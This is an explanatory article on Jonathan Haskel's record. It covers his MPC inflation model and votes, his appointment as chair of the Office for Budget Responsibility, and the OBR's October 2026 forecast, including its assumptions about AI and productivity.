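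Suppose higher energy prices push the price level from 100 to 104 in April. Annual inflation is 4% for a year, then falls to zero because the following April's prices are compared with 104. Raising interest rates would do little, because it would not increase the supply of gas and would take effect only after inflation had fallen. But if workers win a 2% pay rise to recover half their loss, firms' costs go up and prices rise by another 2%. Economists call this a second-round effect, and the model is meant to measure its size.

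In simplified form, the model has one equation for prices and one for wages:

$$\Delta p_t=\Delta w_t+\Delta z_t$$

$$\Delta w_t=\pi^e_t+\alpha(p_{t-1}-p^e_{t-1})+\beta\left[(1-\alpha)x_t+\alpha\Delta x_t\right]$$

Price inflation $\Delta p$ equals wage growth $\Delta w$ plus the change in other costs $\Delta z$, such as energy. Wage growth depends on expected inflation $\pi^e$, on how far last period's prices $p$ exceeded what people had expected ($p^e$), and on labour market tightness $x$, the number of vacancies per unemployed person. The catch-up parameter $\alpha$ measures how far workers recover losses from inflation they did not foresee. If $\alpha$ is zero and expectations stay fixed, an energy shock causes a single burst of inflation. A tight labour market, by contrast, raises wages every period for as long as it lasts.

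Two more equations describe how expectations of inflation over the next year and over the long run respond to actual inflation. Haskel and colleagues estimated all four equations using quarterly data, allowing for effects delayed by up to a year. They then calculated how a typical pre-pandemic shock would affect annual inflation.

| Shock | Peak effect on annual inflation | How quickly it fades | Largest recent shock, relative to a typical one |
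|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Just under 0.2 points | Near zero after a year | 13.5 times |
| Food prices | 0.3 points | Still 0.02 points after four years | 3.5 times |
| Supply-chain disruption | 0.03 points | Near zero after about two years | 9.7 times |

An extra percentage point of inflation had very little direct effect on the inflation people expected over the following year, and even less on their long-run expectations. The catch-up effect was also close to zero in the long run, but it temporarily added about 1 percentage point to annualised wage growth between early 2022 and mid-2023, and about 0.4 points to inflation over 2022 and 2023.

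Tightness had a larger and more lasting effect. An increase of 0.5 in the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people eventually raises annual wage growth by

$$\frac{0.5\times2.102}{1-0.596}=2.6\text{ points}$$

where 2.102 is the combined effect of tightness over the previous year and 0.596 measures how much of past wage growth carries forward.

### What the model attributes to energy, food and jobs

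The economists ran the model with all the shocks included, then removed them one at a time to measure how much each contributed to actual inflation. In 2021 inflation averaged 4.8% on an annualised quarterly basis, 2.8 percentage points above target. Energy contributed 1.7 points and supply chains 0.8. In 2022 energy had its biggest effect in the spring, and food became important from the third quarter. By 2023 falling energy prices were pulling inflation down.

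Haskel used results like these to defend the decision not to raise rates in mid-2021, arguing that the shocks were of a kind that normally fades. The evidence for this is stronger for energy than for supply chains. The estimated effect of supply-chain disruption is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 0.8 points could easily be wrong. A model of typical shocks also gives the decision only limited support when the largest energy shock was more than 13 times the typical size and others followed it.

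The labour market's estimated contribution to inflation depends on how tight it would have been without the pandemic. The main calculation assumes that tightness would have stayed at its late-2019 level, the highest in the pre-pandemic data. On that assumption, additional tightness added an average of only 0.5 percentage points to inflation in 2022 and 2023. The estimate rises to 1.3 points if tightness would have fallen back to its 2012–2019 average, and to 1.8 points if it would have fallen back to its 1990–2019 average.

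The model also casts doubt on Haskel's first dissents. In the model, if the pandemic had never happened and the labour market had stayed as it was, inflation would have climbed to 3.4% by early 2024. In 2019 Haskel and Saunders emphasised that vacancies were falling, whereas the model gives more weight to how high they still were. A cut in Bank Rate would have made the labour market tighter.

Studies using other methods have found a smaller role for jobs and wages. Haskel and colleagues cite work by Swati Dhingra, another external member of the MPC, and Jack Page, who traced the costs of producing consumer goods and found that energy and imports explained much of British inflation, while wages explained less. An IMF analysis also found that labour market tightness played a small role in Britain. The disagreement mattered for policy, because Dhingra repeatedly voted for lower rates than the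 majority while Haskel voted for higher ones.

### The last votes

In the November 2023 speech, Haskel accepted that energy and food shocks would fade but argued that the shortage of workers would keep inflation up. Labour-market tightness was still more than twice its historical average and, at the rate it was falling, would take at least a year to return to normal. Even on that assumption, the model projected inflation well above 2% at the end of 2026, a slower fall than the MPC was forecasting. Haskel also worried that employers and jobseekers were finding it harder to match up than before the pandemic, and that weak productivity growth was raising costs.

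He voted for a further rise until February 2024, then joined the majority in holding rates from March. Inflation returned to 2% in May. In July, he said in *UK inflation* that he would rather hold rates until it was more certain that underlying pressures had "subsided sustainably". He compared the episode with the 1970s, when inflation also started with large, unexpected rises in the price of imported commodities but then followed a very different course. At his last meeting, Haskel, Mann, Megan Greene and Huw Pill voted to hold, but the other five members voted to cut, and Bank Rate fell to 5%.

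### How the votes look in hindsight

In July 2021 Haskel expected inflation of just over 3% by the end of the year, but it reached 5.4%, before peaking at 11.1% in October 2022. Haldane's warnings look better by comparison. An interest-rate rise in the summer of 2021 would have had much of its effect around the time of the peak.

The Economics Observatory criticises the Bank's forecasting more generally, arguing that better statistical methods for handling sudden breaks in the data could have reduced its difficulties, although it accepts that other central banks made similar errors. Haskel's colleague Broadbent (2024) offers the main defence in *From NICE… to not so nice*, arguing that several large global shocks had affected supply and costs more than demand. Outside forecasters had done no better. In February 2021 the Bank forecast inflation of 2.1% for early 2023, and the highest outside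 forecast was 2.5%.

If labour-market tightness added between 0.5 and 1.8 points to inflation in 2022 and 2023, as Haskel's own model estimates, then a committee that had kept the labour market at its normal level would have prevented only a small part of the surge. This calculation is incomplete, because the model has no equation for monetary policy and leaves out the effect of interest rates on the exchange rate. But it suggests that the error in July 2021 was mostly in forecasting and that the resulting policy did less harm. The vote to hold rates in November 2021 is harder to defend, because vacancies were already high, but it delayed a small rise by only six weeks.

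Haskel's votes for faster rises in 2022 look sound in hindsight, because the committee eventually raised Bank Rate to 5.25%, far above any level he voted for that year.

The evidence is less favourable to the votes for 5.5%. Inflation fell to 2% by May 2024 without the extra rise. Haskel and colleagues report that their price equation overestimated annualised inflation by about 1.5 points in both the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, when Haskel was using the model to argue for higher rates.

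The evidence better supports his final vote, which was to wait before cutting. Inflation dipped to 1.7% in September 2024 but rose to 3.8% by July 2025. Higher household bills, food prices and employment taxes caused part of that increase, and holding Bank Rate at 5.25% for a few more months would not have prevented them. But pay was also still growing too quickly for 2% inflation, and Haskel had wanted that underlying pressure to subside before the first cut.

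## From official statistics to the Office for Budget Responsibility

For most of his time on the MPC, Haskel also sat on the board of the UK Statistics Authority, so he helped to oversee the figures the committee used. The Bank of England says he left the board in January 2023, while HM Treasury says he left in 2022. He has also chaired the ONS's advisory board on inflation figures.

### Better data on prices, worse data on hours

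In March 2026 the ONS began using supermarket scanner data to measure inflation. Price collectors traditionally recorded the shelf prices of a sample of products. Scanner data come from the tills, so they show what customers paid and how much they bought. If a shop sells 100 jars of coffee at £6 and then 300 at £4 during a promotion, a collector who visits before the promotion records £6, but the average price paid is £4.50. Haskel told the Treasury Committee in July 2026 that the new system handles tens of millions of observations with open-source code, which new staff can read. He thought the rest of the ONS could learn from it.

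The Labour Force Survey had much worse problems. The ONS asks households about their work and has used the answers to estimate the hours in its labour productivity figures. Fewer households have responded since the pandemic. When productivity grows by less than 1% a year, a 1% error in hours can hide a whole year's growth.

Haskel partly blamed these faults for the OBR's lateness in downgrading its productivity forecast. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained that the OBR had spent years expecting productivity growth to return to the 2% a year seen before 2008. Haskel replied that the OBR had cut its forecast several times, and that economists would have been much more confident about an earlier downgrade if the data on hours had been sound. He said the ONS collected public-health data very well during the pandemic but then took on too much work. He reminded MPs that he had sat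 on the statistics board himself, so his judgement was not detached.

### A sudden vacancy and a slow replacement

The Budget Responsibility Committee, which has a chair and two other members, runs the OBR and is responsible for its forecasts. In November 2025 outsiders gained access to the OBR's forecast before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented her Budget. According to Hansard's *OBR* (2025), the OBR's own review found "systemic issues" and called the episode the "worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR". Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December, the day the review came out. Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* reports that the other two members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, led the organisation in the meantime.

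The Treasury advertised the post in February 2026. Haskel applied, and a panel of civil servants and one outside expert interviewed him on 8 May. The Treasury offered him the job on 19 June, and Reeves announced the nomination on 23 June. The Treasury Committee questioned him on 15 July and published its consent the next day.

By law the Treasury Committee can veto any appointment to, or dismissal from, the OBR's three-member committee. According to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), George Osborne, as Chancellor, wanted the veto to put the OBR's independence beyond doubt. MPs need time to use the veto, and in *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) the Treasury Committee complained that it had only three weeks' notice. The MPs had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a chair leaves, to allow time to find someone else if they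 refused. Hughes's sudden resignation made that impossible, but the Treasury then took more than six months to name a successor. The committee warned that the Treasury "cannot take a leisurely approach" and then expect MPs to hurry.

The MPs were nonetheless satisfied with Haskel's competence and independence. He had presented himself as a continuity candidate. He opposed having the OBR cost opposition parties' plans before elections because he thought it would need far more staff and raise constitutional problems. John Grady, a Labour MP, asked what he would do if a Chancellor cut the OBR's funding or pressed it to change a forecast. Haskel said he would talk to the Treasury first and, if that failed, come back to the committee, a step he called "the nuclear option".

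### How often to change the productivity forecast

Haskel told MPs that the OBR should set a very high bar for changing its productivity forecast, because so many other figures depend on it. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) repeats a November 2025 estimate that annual borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it grew half a point more slowly. In rough proportion, each tenth of a point changes annual borrowing by £8 billion to £10 billion. If an OBR chair changed the forecast often, the money available to Chancellors would repeatedly rise or fall by large amounts.

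In September 2025 Haskel took part in a review of productivity forecasting at the Congressional Budget Office, the OBR's American counterpart. The method that fitted best there was roughly an average of the past 25 years, with slightly more weight on the last 20. He thought the OBR could improve on this by looking at each industry separately, since some had done extraordinarily badly and others, such as North Sea oil, were very volatile. He also wanted forecasters to be "a bit bolder and a bit more speculative about AI".

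These two wishes conflict. A high bar protects the OBR from the suspicion that it adjusts its forecasts to suit a government, but also makes the OBR slow to correct a mistake. If AI does raise productivity, strong enough evidence may arrive years after the effect begins. Haskel did not tell MPs what evidence would be enough.

### The argument over a ten-year forecast

The OBR's main forecast covers five years. Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat MP, worried that this pushes ministers towards measures that help the public finances quickly, such as spending cuts, and away from investments that take longer to pay off. Doug Elmendorf, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, had urged the committee to back a ten-year forecast.

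Haskel was uneasy about the idea. In the American version, he said, GDP follows a wiggly line for five years and a straight one for the next five, so the later years add little. Coghlan, a former financial modeller, answered that a straight line is fine if it has a good basis, and that public research might start to bring benefits only after eight years. Haskel accepted this for slow-moving trends such as productivity, but said a government with a good long-run scheme should go ahead with it whatever the forecast shows.

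The MPs were not persuaded, and in September the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) recommended an additional ten-year forecast, with the government's fiscal rules still judged on the five-year one. The longer forecast would let ministers show the later benefits of a research programme or a railway. It would do less to address Dean's worry, because a Chancellor close to breaking a fiscal rule would still need measures that bring benefits within five years.

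### Which policies count

The OBR scores a policy's effect on the economy's capacity, meaning it includes the estimated effect in its forecast, only if there is credible evidence that the effect is lasting and amounts to at least 0.1% of potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Haskel did not plan to change this threshold. He reasoned that with growth of about 1.4% a year, the economy grows by about 7% over five years, so a policy has to add or subtract only a seventieth of that growth to meet it.

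Dean objected that a government might pass a series of useful measures that each fall just short. Haskel agreed that the OBR should assess related measures together. He was also happy for the Treasury to publish its own estimate when it thinks the OBR has undervalued a policy.

The OBR's record suggests it has good reason to be cautious. In November 2023 it assumed that expanding Talking Therapies, a mental health service, would put 10,000 more people in work, but the government never delivered the expansion. Another scheme, Connect to Work, will reach about a third fewer people by 2028–29 than the OBR assumed.

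Haskel wanted more detail on public investment. The OBR assumes that a 1% rise in the stock of public assets raises output by about 0.1%, whether the money goes on roads, rail or research. His work suggests that public research has large returns, so separate estimates for each type of investment could make science spending look better in the forecast.

### The Employment Rights Act

The hardest questions at the July hearing were about the Employment Rights Act, which Haskel had criticised before it became law. In October 2025 he had told MPs that additional labour market regulation was "really bad", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Financing the real economy* (2025). At the hearing Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative MP, quoted him as having told Parliament that the bill would "subtract from growth" and was bad for intangible investment. She asked whether he stood by his words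 and whether the OBR would now score the Act.

Haskel said that he did, "in a broad sense". His evidence was that countries with stricter labour market regulation, as scored by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to invest less in intangibles. To apply this to Britain, he would need to work out how each part of the Act changes the UK's score on matters such as dismissal, and then what the new score implies for investment. The government was still consulting on many of the details. When Baldwin asked whether the total effect would exceed 0.1%, Haskel answered, "I really do not know."

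His earlier statement was therefore firmer than the evidence justified. Countries with strict labour laws differ in many other ways, and Haskel himself called the data very noisy. The correlation is a reason to expect some harm, but it is little evidence of how much.

The OBR reached a similar position in October, after most of the consultations had ended. It judged that the Act would probably reduce output, because greater uncertainty, less flexibility and higher labour costs would outweigh any improvement in workers' productivity. But it found no clear evidence that the loss would exceed the threshold, and left the forecast unchanged. It also thought the final reforms would do substantially less damage than the 2024 proposals.

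### Fiscal experience and spare capacity

Haskel had acknowledged in a written questionnaire that he had less experience of fiscal forecasting than of other work. Julie Minns, a Labour MP, asked whether the public finances would get less attention with two former MPC members, Haskel and Miles, on a committee of three. Haskel said that he would have a lot to learn and would rely on Josephs and the OBR's specialist staff. The OBR also depends on the tax and welfare departments for much of its modelling. Haskel saw no practical alternative, because so few people fully understand some taxes. This reliance is reasonable for a small organisation, but it means the new chair will depend heavily on other people's judgement in fiscal forecasting, the part of the job he knows least.

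The Bank of England thought the economy had some spare capacity, meaning workers and equipment that firms could bring into use without raising inflation. Haskel thought there was less of it, because the pandemic had done lasting damage to the labour market. More people were outside the workforce, unemployed people seemed less well matched to vacancies, and wages were growing faster than the Bank could explain. Coghlan pointed out that much of this depends on the Labour Force Survey, and Haskel accepted that the survey's faults made his judgement less certain.

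Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, asked whether these "non-standard views" would influence the OBR's forecasts. Haskel replied that part of him wanted to say "I hope not", since he would be one voice among several. The October forecast is consistent with that answer. The OBR estimated that output would be 1.1% below potential on average in 2026 and 2027, a wider gap than the 0.7% it had forecast in March.

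### AI in the forecast and in the office

When Dean described him as an AI optimist, Haskel agreed. He said the technology was changing so fast that a discussion in February would have reached completely different conclusions from one in July. He was optimistic about its effect on private firms, and his research had linked AI to the recent acceleration in US productivity. He was more worried about Britain's public sector, where he saw problems with management and measurement.

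The OBR already uses some AI, and Haskel was keen to explore building tools such as Claude and Codex into its daily work, as scientists at Imperial have done. He was fairly confident the OBR had fixed the basic security that every organisation needs since the early release. Using the most advanced AI tools would require a higher level of security, and he was less sure the OBR had reached it. After his predecessor lost the job over an error, he wanted to make that decision early but move carefully.

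### The October 2026 forecast

The OBR published its first forecast under Haskel on 28 October 2026, alongside the Budget. Haskel, Miles and Josephs present it as their joint view. Haskel probably had limited influence on it, because he started on 1 September and the OBR completed its main economic forecast, excluding the Budget measures, on 8 September. The three were due to answer MPs' questions on 4 November, according to the Treasury Committee's *Budget 2026* (2026).

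| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth by 2030 | 0.8% a year | 0.8% a year |
| Average growth in potential output, 2026–2030 | 1.25% a year | 1.25% a year |
| GDP growth in 2027 | about 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Average inflation, 2026 and 2027 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Average gap between output and potential, 2026 and 2027 | −0.7% | −1.1% |
| Headroom in 2029–30 | £22bn (November 2025) | £15bn |

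Most of the changes came from the conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices, and from higher interest rates. The OBR expected wages to add less to inflation than after the 2022 energy shock, because there were fewer than half as many vacancies per unemployed person. Haskel had used the same ratio in his inflation model at the Bank.

The forecast for labour productivity changed little. The OBR expected growth to slow to 0.7% in 2027 and then rise to 1.1% by 2031. Stronger business investment and a good first half of 2026 left the expected level of productivity in 2030 about 0.2% higher than in the March forecast.

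Headroom is the margin by which the government is forecast to meet its fiscal rule, which requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The OBR did not formally assess the rule in March, so the table gives the figure from the November 2025 Budget. Haskel had told MPs that he regretted the media's fixation on headroom, and the OBR's figures support his view. Its forecasts of borrowing three years ahead have typically been wrong by £34 billion, more than twice the £15 billion margin. The £7 billion fall in headroom reduced the estimated chance of meeting the rule only from 59% to 56%.

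The forecast assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, slightly below the 0.3 points that Haskel and his co-authors estimated for Europe and far below the roughly 1 point they estimated for the United States. Its TFP growth is unchanged since March, and it is much more cautious than Haskel had called for.

British data gave the OBR few grounds for going further. In September 2026, 30% of businesses reported using some kind of AI, twice the share two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication had grown by 7.6% a year since late 2024, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth had also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters much less. Output per worker in health and social work was also rising, by 1.5% a year, after falling between 2022 and 2024. If that continues, the public sector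 will hold back productivity less than Haskel feared.

### What the new data on hours changed

After the OBR had finished its main forecast, the ONS published new estimates of hours worked. Its old method had implied that, for several years, full-time employees took less holiday on average than the legal minimum. The ONS now uses more sources and assumes that people take all the leave they are entitled to. This lowers estimated hours worked and so raises estimated output per hour.

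| Average annual growth, 2010–2024 | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Output per worker | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Average hours | 0.2% | −0.3% |

On the new figures, productivity still slowed after the financial crisis, but by less, and Britain's record looks closer to that of other large rich economies. The OBR's forecast of 1.1% growth by 2031 also looks more like a continuation of the recent trend than a recovery.

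The new data complicate Haskel's explanation for the late downgrade. If the ONS had used this method earlier, growth in output per hour would have looked stronger, and economists would have had less reason to cut their forecasts. The evidence better supports his point about the noise in recent figures. The OBR compared the official measure of output per hour since the pandemic with one based mainly on tax records, and found similarly weak growth overall but considerably different paths. Anyone relying on a single measure could easily have misjudged the trend.

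The revision should matter less for the public finances. Wages and tax receipts depend mainly on output per worker, which barely changed. The assumption that everyone takes their full holiday is also strong, and the ONS is still investigating it. The OBR left the new figures out of the October forecast and will decide at the next one whether they justify a change.
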